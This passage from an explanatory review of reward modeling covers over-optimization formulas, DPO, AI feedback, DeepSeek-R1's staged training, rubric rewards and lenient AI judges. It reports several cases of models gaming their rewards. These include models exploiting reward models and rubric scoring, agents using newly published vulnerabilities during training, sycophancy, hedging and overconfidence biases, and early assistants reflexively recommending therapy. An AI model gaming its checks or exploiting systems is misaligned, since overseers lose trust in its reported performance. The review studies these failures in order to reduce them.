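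The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast optimization improves the true score, and β how fast the proxy's errors undo the improvement. Both depend on the method, and β gets smaller as the reward model gets larger.

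For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. The divergence for the best of n replies is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to choosing from about 150 replies, which raises the gold score by 1. Choosing from 60,000 replies raises it by only 0.66, although the chosen reply has a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

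They also tested the KL penalty and found it no better than stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings. Anthropic used a penalty with a weight of only 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary. The penalty is a convenient way to limit how far a model moves, but there is little evidence here that it leads to better replies.

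Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, and beyond that more data gave higher gold scores. The formula may also explain why Anthropic's weekly updates worked. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the final score is βd log k higher than with a single stage. This assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, which nobody had tested.

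Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far to optimize with a given amount of data. They prove that in a simplified model, where the true quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. A developer with few comparisons gains nothing by allowing a larger KL divergence, and risks over-optimization.

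Because of the logarithm, adding more comparisons improves the result slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Experiments over that range again used a large reward model in place of people, and the best achievable gold score fitted a straight line in √log M very well. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost equally well, but both fits imply sharply diminishing returns.

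All of these gold-score experiments leave out errors by the raters, because they treat the gold score as the truth and measure only how far the proxy departs from it. If raters prefer the wrong reply, training with even a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will lead the assistant to write it.

### Length, confidence and agreement

Length is the best-documented example of a reward model favoring the wrong feature. If longer replies in the training data are usually more informative and raters prefer them, the reward model may give high scores to length itself, even in replies far longer than any the raters saw. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, optimized models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

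A reward model can also overapply the instructions given to raters. OpenAI told its contractors to reward replies that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to favor hedging.

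Anthropic's reward models made the opposite mistake. In one test, they scored an honest "I don't know" far below a fluent explanation of American presidential elections that gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The researchers had written both replies, whereas the reward models had been trained only on replies written by models, which may explain why the error was so large. But the crowdworkers made similar mistakes, often preferring replies with web addresses that did not work because they rarely checked them.

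Harmlessness training went wrong for a different reason. Because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply each time, the data contained many examples of what not to say but few of how to answer a difficult message well. Early versions of the assistant learned to recommend therapy or professional help to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. Anthropic partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in training.

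A bias toward agreement can enter the same way as a bias toward length, because a comparison records which reply the rater preferred but not why. If raters tend to favor replies that share their opinions or accept their assumptions, the reward model will learn to score sycophancy highly. InstructGPT sometimes accepted false assumptions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of such questions in the training data, so it isn't evidence that raters favored agreement. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged replies to other people's prompts. The bias is probably stronger when people judge replies to their own messages, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did and as users do when they press a thumbs-up button.

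### Removing the reward model or the human raters

InstructGPT's method needs several large models in memory at once and a good deal of tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, that trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. It starts from the policy that would be best for a reward r under a KL penalty of weight β:

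π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. This is the general version of the rule for pass-or-fail rewards under a KL penalty. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

So any policy implies a reward, apart from the term with Z(x), which would be very hard to calculate. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both replies in a comparison and disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves

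loss = −log σ(β · log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − β · log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)))

The only unknown here is the policy π, so a developer can train it directly, much as in supervised fine-tuning. Each step makes the winning reply more likely and the losing one less likely, relative to the starting model. With β = 0.1, predicting the winner with 73% confidence requires a difference of 10 in the log ratios, so the winner must become about 22,000 times more likely relative to the loser. For a winning reply of 200 tokens, raising each token's probability by only about 5% is enough.

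DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and in the original experiments it did as well as PPO-based methods or better. It still needs comparisons and a starting model. In its basic form, the assistant learns only from replies already in the data and gets no scores for new ones.

Removing the reward model does not stop over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true score and found that DPO and related methods followed the same formula as reinforcement learning, with quality rising and then falling. Smaller models relied more on length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

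Letting a language model do the comparing also simplifies the pipeline. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that AI-generated preferences worked about as well as human ones for summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Training on AI preferences could improve a supervised model even when that same model did the labeling. In a variant called direct RLAIF, a language model scored each reply during training, which worked better than first training a reward model on AI labels.

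| Method | Who judges the replies | Separate reward model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's method | People | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Usually people | No | No |
| AI-generated preferences | A language model | Yes | Yes |
| Direct RLAIF | A language model, during training | No | Yes |

AI labels are far cheaper than human labels, but they replace the human raters' biases with the labeling model's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that an AI judge's bias or overconfidence can distort what the assistant learns. Collecting more labels from the same judge would not correct this.

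### One reply at a time

All these methods usually score a single reply. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI drew a customer's prompt at random, had the model write one reply, scored it and ended the episode. Only about 8% of the customer prompts in the ranking data were chats. Anthropic's crowdworkers held whole conversations, with about four comparisons in each, but each time they chose only the next reply, before seeing how it would affect the rest of the conversation.

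A reward model can favor a reply that fits the earlier turns of a conversation, but its score doesn't depend on what the user says or does next. If someone asks for help with a failed software installation, asking which operating system they use could save them a lot of time. But a rater comparing this question with a confident list of fixes may well prefer the list. Training would then discourage the question even if it leads to more working installations. NJFun, by contrast, could learn that confirming a caller's town was worth an extra turn.

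Scoring single replies is convenient for developers, but the score comes before anyone has acted on the reply. Silver and Sutton call this kind of reward a prejudgement.

### Preference reward models in 2026

Developers still use preference scores, but for a smaller part of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that preference tuning "shapes taste well and correctness poorly", and that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained only with verifiable rewards. A program could check the answer to every prompt in the reinforcement learning data, so the developers saw no reason to add a reward model whose noise might obscure the signal.

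No program can check whether writing is good, so assistants that also have to write well still need some other measure of quality. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage training recipe from Amazon. Training on preference scores comes last, after supervised fine-tuning and stages for reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools. The researchers put it there because they considered its reward the easiest to game and wanted to limit the model's exposure to it.

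This final stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares replies, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The original developer's own trained version of the same base model still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%. The score on one web search test fell from 54.0 to 51.4, while scores on two others hardly changed. Since both the reward and Arena-Hard measure how much a judge likes a reply, the gains are better evidence of more pleasing writing than of more useful answers.

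Some developers use an AI judge instead of a preference reward model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a language model to score replies for human preference and combining this score with rewards for following instructions and using tools. When the developers trained one ability at a time, the model often learned to exploit that ability's reward and got worse at everything else, so they trained all the abilities together. *RRC* (2026) compares two kinds of reward model for open-ended chat, where no rule can check the reply. One kind gives only a score, like InstructGPT's, and the other writes out its reasons before judging.

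## DeepSeek-R1: checkable tasks first, general conversation afterwards

Amazon trained Rufus-Air on preference scores only after it had learned to reason, write code and use tools. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used a similar order for R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek first described the training in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature with a long supplement, gives a fuller account. R1 is still one of the best-documented chatbots trained on both verifiable and learned rewards. DeepSeek has since replaced it with stronger models, so R1's scores are useful mainly for comparing its training stages.

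### R1-Zero: rewards for correct answers and format

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero, using V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. The researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that imitating human solutions would keep the model from finding better ones. They used a short prompt to instruct the model to reason first and then answer, with each part between set markers.

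The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers properly. Neither depended on the quality of the reasoning. A program compared answers to mathematics problems with reference answers and ran code against test cases. Science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options, so a random guess would be correct between one time in eight and one time in four. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct.

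Even simple checks can take work to build. When DeepSeek later collected 7,655 programming problems for R1, the official tests were not public, so it had an older model write programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek then used solutions known to be correct to help remove invalid cases, and kept those that caught incorrect solutions.

At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, and the algorithm compared each solution's reward with the average for that question. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions, roughly 20 times the number of replies in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not use a critic to predict the final reward from a partial solution, partly because this is hard when the model often goes back and corrects itself.

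On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The starting rate was high enough for learning to begin. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.844¹⁶, or 93%, so few groups of attempts at that level would give the model nothing to learn from. DeepSeek credits the pretraining data, which contained a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Some of the web pages in that data contained answers by OpenAI's models.

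R1-Zero's solutions grew to thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Guo and colleagues say that the model's habits, such as checking its own work, seemed to emerge by themselves. Nobody rewarded these habits directly, but the pretraining data probably contained examples, so reinforcement learning may have made existing habits more frequent instead of creating new ones.

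### Why R1-Zero was hard to talk to

R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning, and its text was hard to read. After reasoning at length, it gave the final answer without summarizing how it got there. It was also weak at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered.

The reward explains much of this language mixing. A solution that switched languages halfway received the same reward as one entirely in English, as long as the answer was right and the markers were present. The KL penalty did little to prevent the mixing. Its weight was 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model changed, but not how far it could move from ordinary text over the whole of training. Lewis and colleagues' bargaining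 programs drifted away from English for a related reason when both sides learned at once.

### From R1-Zero to R1 in four stages

To make a usable chatbot, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base. It first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples made from R1-Zero's solutions. It kept solutions with correct answers and a readable format, and people rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The rewritten reasoning used "I" more often, because DeepSeek thought users would find this more engaging. DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that this may also lead people to trust the model more than they should.

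The second stage used reinforcement learning only on checkable questions and added a reward for keeping to one language. This reward was the share of the reasoning's words that were in the target language, so 900 words out of 1,000 earned 0.9. In a test on a smaller model, language mixing got steadily worse without this reward and stayed under control with it. The reward hardly changed mathematics scores but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the loss to make the text more readable.

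To make training examples for a third stage, DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each question from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, and discarded those whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. Where no fixed rule could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing chatbot, compared it with a reference answer. This produced about 600,000 examples. Another 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, and came partly from DeepSeek-V3's own training data. Fine-tuning on both sets gave the model general skills that the checkable questions had not taught. Nearly all the examples contained a single exchange, which DeepSeek says may limit R1 in longer conversations.

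The last stage was reinforcement learning on both checkable and general prompts, with the following rewards:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Final answer matches the reference |
| Programming | 17,000, plus 8,000 bugs to fix | Code passes the tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Correct option or number |
| Writing, editing, factual questions, role-play | 66,000 | Score from a helpfulness reward model |
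| Safety | 12,000 | Score from a safety reward model |

The rewards for format and for keeping to one language applied to both checkable and general prompts. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety model scored both the reasoning and the answer, because harmful content can appear in either.

The helpfulness model learned from DeepSeek-V3's judgements, although Guo and colleagues describe the learned rewards as a way to capture human preferences. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of replies four times, with the replies in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. To avoid teaching the reward model to favor long replies, DeepSeek also made sure that preferred and rejected replies had similar lengths overall. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts whose replies were labeled safe or unsafe.

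DeepSeek-V3's instructions for judging said that when a request is ambiguous, asking for clarification is more helpful than guessing. This could reduce the bias against useful questions that comes from scoring one reply at a time. But DeepSeek-V3 still had to judge a question without seeing how the user would answer it.

### Why the preference reward came last

DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because it had found that models exploit such reward models during long training. Retraining the reward model to counter this would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

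The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added the general prompts and preference rewards only for the final 400. If each step still used 512 replies, those 400 steps covered about 205,000 replies, including some to checkable questions. InstructGPT's training used a similar number, 256,000, so R1's training with preference rewards was short only compared with its training on checkable tasks.

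The supplement gives an example of what DeepSeek wanted to avoid. In a run of about 700 steps with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, but programming scores can't show whether people liked the replies less. The model may have exploited faults in the helpfulness score, or it may have lost a skill the score did not measure.

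Guo and colleagues say that tasks such as writing are difficult to reward as reliably as mathematics. For those tasks they used supervised examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and they describe longer training as an open problem.

### Chat scores at each stage

DeepSeek tested the model after every stage, and the results give some idea of what each stage contributed to its conversational ability. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's replies with another model's. IF-Eval tests whether replies follow instructions about format. The last row shows DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model with less emphasis on reasoning.

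| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | IF-Eval | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 24.7 | 53.6 | 46.6 | 77.9 |
| After the starting examples | 50.1 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 59.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 55.8 | 73.2 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| After the 800,000 examples | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 83.3 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 39.2 |

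Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks did little to improve chat. It raised the score on the AIME math test by 15 points and on AlpacaEval by about 6, but Arena-Hard fell by about 4 and IF-Eval hardly changed. Earlier training on a few thousand examples in a conversational style had already put the model far ahead of R1-Zero on all three chat measures.

The last stage added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. The preference rewards probably account for most of this, because the earlier stage with only checkable rewards produced no similar gain. The scores aren't enough to confirm this, because they don't separate the first 1,300 steps from the final 400.

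The gain may also overstate how much better R1 became at conversation. DeepSeek-V3 had judged replies for the helpfulness model using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the training reward closely resembled one of the tests. An AI judge rated R1's replies far higher than R1-Zero's, but R1 was no more accurate on SimpleQA, a test of little-known facts, where it answered 30.1% of questions correctly, compared with 30.3% for R1-Zero.

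R1 also beat DeepSeek-V3 on both tests with an AI judge, which is some evidence that learning to reason helps with general requests. But R1 had different training examples and a different final training stage, so its training on checkable tasks may not be the reason for its lead. DeepSeek-V3 remained slightly better at following format instructions.

Reasoning could help with ordinary requests if a model uses it to consider what the user wants before answering. For some of the general examples, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 write out its reasoning before the answer, though not for messages as simple as "hello". DeepSeek reports that this made the model better at working out users' intentions and noticing format requirements. The model learned to apply reasoning to general requests from these examples, so it did not have to generalize from mathematics on its own.

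### Transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests transfer more directly. The researchers used one training recipe and separately varied the prompts a model trained on and whether a reward model or a fixed check scored its replies.

Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics with an answer check. Transfer from mathematics to chat was much weaker. Improvement on open-ended tasks required a reward model and was larger when the training prompts were more open-ended. With a fixed check, improvement on those tasks leveled off regardless of the prompts. The results held for different reward models, model families and judges.

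The weak transfer to open-ended tasks is consistent with R1's small gain on chat tests after its second stage. But the 2026 study also casts doubt on the idea that reasoning has to come first, because training on chat prompts with a reward model improved reasoning without earlier stages to strengthen it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include R1, takes that view of R1, saying that DeepSeek could introduce preference rewards only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

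This seems to conflict with DeepSeek's observation that the helpfulness reward damaged programming, perhaps because a model with little training in reasoning can gain from almost any sensible reward, while a model already trained at length on checkable problems has more to lose. The study used base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, among others, and had them answer without long reasoning first. It also covered only single replies, so neither it nor R1's chat scores can show whether training on checkable tasks makes a model better at conversations with many turns.

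### Rewards for open-ended prompts since R1

DeepSeek's later models use different rewards for open-ended prompts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a December 2025 model that learned from examples written by specialist models, each trained for an area such as mathematics, programming or web search. The final model then went through a single stage of reinforcement learning that combined reasoning, agent tasks and general requests. DeepSeek found that this balanced the different skills and avoided the forgetting that often comes with training in several stages.

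Reasoning and agent tasks still used rule-based rewards. For general requests, a *generative reward model* (a language model that writes out a judgement) graded replies against a rubric specific to each prompt. The combined stage lasted thousands of steps, so DeepSeek seems to have become willing to train on learned rewards for far longer than R1's 400 steps. Post-training as a whole used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining.

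*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional reward models that output only a number. Instead, the model in training judges its own replies, again with rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its replies. DeepSeek says that the model's reasoning makes the scores robust, and that this approach needs only a small, varied set of human labels. If so, training on checkable tasks could indirectly help conversation by producing a better judge. But a model that grades its own replies may miss its own mistakes.

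DeepSeek-V4's final model no longer goes through a combined stage of reinforcement learning. Success signals train the specialists, and the final model learns from more than ten of them by *on-policy distillation*. It writes its own replies, and training minimizes

loss = Σ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where π is the final model, πᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. This is the same measure of distance as in a KL penalty, but it brings the model closer to the specialists instead of keeping it near its starting point. It also makes credit assignment much easier. A pass-or-fail reward gives one number for a reply of 5,000 tokens, while distillation compares the model's word choices with a specialist's at all 5,000.

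DeepSeek kept this method for V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026. According to the model card, which DeepInfra reproduces, the training algorithms are unchanged and the important changes are in the data, including many automatically generated agent tasks. DeepSeek (2026) says the model scores higher on benchmarks than its previous flagship, V4-Pro, because of new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning.

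Reward hacking still occurs. TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that agents occasionally used newly published vulnerabilities during training. R1 had little opportunity to do anything similar on mathematics questions, because it could only submit an answer. An agent that can run software has more ways to pass a check without doing the task.

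## Rubrics and reference answers: breaking a good reply into checks

DeepSeek could check R1's mathematics against known answers, but it needed a learned score for writing and advice. Another option is a *rubric*, which divides the quality of a reply into weighted criteria that are easier to check separately. No program can decide whether medical advice is good, but an *AI judge*, a language model prompted to grade another model's replies, can look for a safe dose or a warning and mark each criterion pass or fail.

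### How a rubric becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the data company Scale AI trained models this way, using about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Paying experts to write so many rubrics would have been expensive, so GPT-4o wrote the medical ones and o3-mini the science ones. Each model used the question and a reference answer to write seven or eight criteria on average, and labeled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake or omission.

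One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give, over four hours, to a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly can do harm. The table shows five of the rubric's seven criteria, the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to each category, and the marks that three invented replies would get.

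| Criterion | Category | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full correction | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions that the test results indicate severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
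| Avoids leaving out the risks of correcting too quickly | Pitfall | 0.9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The reward is the share of the total weight that a reply earns:

r = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. Reply A recommends the full 780 mEq and scores (1.0 + 0.3) / 3.9 = 0.33. Reply B recommends 150 mEq without showing the formula, and scores 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74.

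The pitfall is a negative criterion, but Gunjal and colleagues worded pitfalls as mistakes to avoid, so a reply earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding the mistake. The formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives pitfalls negative weights and counts only the positive weights in the denominator. With that formula, Reply A would score (1.3 − 0.9) / 3.0 = 0.13.

Reply C explains everything carefully and then recommends 500 mEq. It gets the same 0.74 as reply B, because the points for its explanations make up for the wrong dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that this allows reward hacking, because a model can skip a critical criterion and recover the points on easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria so that a reply gets the points for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. If the dose and the explanation of partial correction formed a group, reply C would fall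 to 0.56 and reply B would stay at 0.74.

A model can also learn from a rubric when every reply to a question would fail a pass-or-fail check. The replies will usually meet different numbers of criteria, so some will score above the average.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall, but a developer can no longer see which criteria earned the points.

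### How much of the gain came from the rubrics

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested it on HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and on GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than training with a judge that rated replies from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

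A smaller experiment separated the effect of the rubrics from that of the reference answers. It used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge rates the reply from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge rates the reply after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
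| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by nearly 8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4. A rubric without a reference answer was only 0.3 points better than a reference answer without a rubric, so a large part of the benefit came from giving the judge information about what a good answer contains.

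HealthBench is a favorable test for this method, because its scores also come from rubrics and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing. A model that had learned to produce answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would do well on it. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, since those questions have fixed answers.

The details of the rubrics mattered less than one might expect. In another comparison, removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged at 37.2%, and removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls had no effect because it is hard for a model to predict another model's mistakes.

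### Turning preferences into multiple-choice questions

A rubric reward depends on the judge's opinion at every step of training. Zhang, Ding and colleagues at Baidu (2025) largely avoided this in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* by changing the task. They took about 20,000 prompts from existing preference data, each with one preferred and one rejected reply. They showed the model both replies in random order and asked which was better. A fixed rule then gave the model 1 for choosing the preferred reply and 0 for choosing the other.

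This trains a model to recognize good replies, in the hope that it will also write better ones. Training on these questions alone made the model's own replies very short, so Zhang and colleagues added some training with an ordinary reward model, at a tenth of the weight and on a small set of prompts.

They tested the method on seven benchmarks for chat, creative writing and following instructions. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with the method averaged 40.8, compared with 37.5 after the same amount of training against the reward model. It scored 39.4 instead of 28.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and 75.7 instead of 69.5 on Creative Writing V3. Training on the same pairs with DPO gave an average of 33.8, so having more preference data probably doesn't explain the gain.

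An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 2.3 points over training with the reward model. A model that didn't reason before answering gained only 0.5 and did worse on three of the seven tests. The method may work mainly by improving how a model reasons about a request. The method also carries over any mistakes in the preference data, such as a bias toward flattery.

### Checking keywords from reference answers

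*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) used reference answers to write checks that a program could run. Before training, GPT-4o-mini listed the key points of each reference answer and picked out short keywords for each point. It also wrote small programs to check style features such as length and formatting. The final reward was the average of a content score and a style score.

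For each key point, the content score compares the keywords in the reply with those in the reference answer:

score = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list

A common subsequence is a series of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. Suppose the reference answer contains "150 mEq", "four hours" and "partial correction", in that order, and the reply contains "partial correction" first and then the other two. The longest common subsequence is "150 mEq" followed by "four hours", so the score is 2/3. The researchers used three reference answers per prompt and took the best match for each key point.

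The checks added less than 1% to the computation that training with random rewards would need. On five open-ended benchmarks, the method beat both a reward model and a rubric judge:

| Training method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Rubric marked by GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 | 37.2 |
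| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keyword and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Jiang and colleagues' method beat fine-tuning on ten times as much data by only 0.6 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger one, although they call its advantage substantial. The advantage was clearer on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where the smaller model averaged 70.0, compared with 66.6 after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples.

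Keywords are a crude measure of meaning. A reply that warned against giving 150 mEq would still contain the right keyword. A good reply could also score badly if it took a different approach from all three references. Keyword matching suits factual answers better than jokes or stories, where the best reply may share few words with any reference.

### Kimi K2's self-critique

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used rubrics to train Kimi K2, a general-purpose model released in July 2025. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), mathematics, code and similar tasks had verifiable rewards, while K2 judged its own replies for creative writing and open-ended questions. It wrote several replies to a prompt, then acted as a critic, ranking them by comparing pairs. To teach it to judge, the developers had first included preference data in its supervised fine-tuning.

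The critic used three kinds of rubric. *Core rubrics* described good conversation in general: clear and relevant, natural and engaging, and objective without flattery. *Prescriptive rubrics* guarded against reward hacking by prohibiting replies from opening with praise, such as "Good question!", or explaining why they were good. Such an explanation might persuade the critic. Moonshot's staff wrote the third kind for particular types of task. Some rubrics were mandatory, but the critic could weigh the others against its own judgment.

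Moonshot kept training the critic during reinforcement learning so that it would remain a good judge as K2 improved. This training used K2's replies to prompts with checkable answers, and the developers expected that learning to recognize correct answers would also improve the critic's judgment of writing. They also set a length limit for each type of task and penalized replies that exceeded it, which made it harder for K2 to score higher by writing more.

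The finished model won 85.0% of comparisons on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts. In July 2025 it ranked fifth on LMSYS Arena, where people vote between anonymous replies, and first among open models. These results measure the whole model, so we can't tell from them how much the self-critique contributed. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the successor that Moonshot has since released.

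Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may have made K2 overconfident. They discouraged phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favored a single clear answer, even when a question had none. InstructGPT, by contrast, hedged too much. In both cases, training pushed a sensible preference about tone too far.

### Lenient judges

GPT-4o-mini, the judge in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, is fairly easy to mislead. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the results for medical questions as shares of all criteria marked.

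| Judge | Agrees with the panel | Wrongly marks as met | Wrongly marks as not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

The weaker judges were mostly too lenient. In training, this is more dangerous than being too strict, because giving credit for bad replies teaches the model to write more of them, while missing some good replies slows learning.

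Mahmoud and colleagues then trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the judge were rejected by all three panel models. With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. HealthBench scores under GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200, and the model had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under GPT-OSS-120B, scores were still rising at the end of training.

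The most common mistake, in about a third of cases, was accepting a reply that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. The judges also credited claims that a reply only implied, or accepted a related topic instead of the exact point required. The mix of mistakes was similar for both judges, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other. A better judge therefore makes fewer of these mistakes but still makes some.

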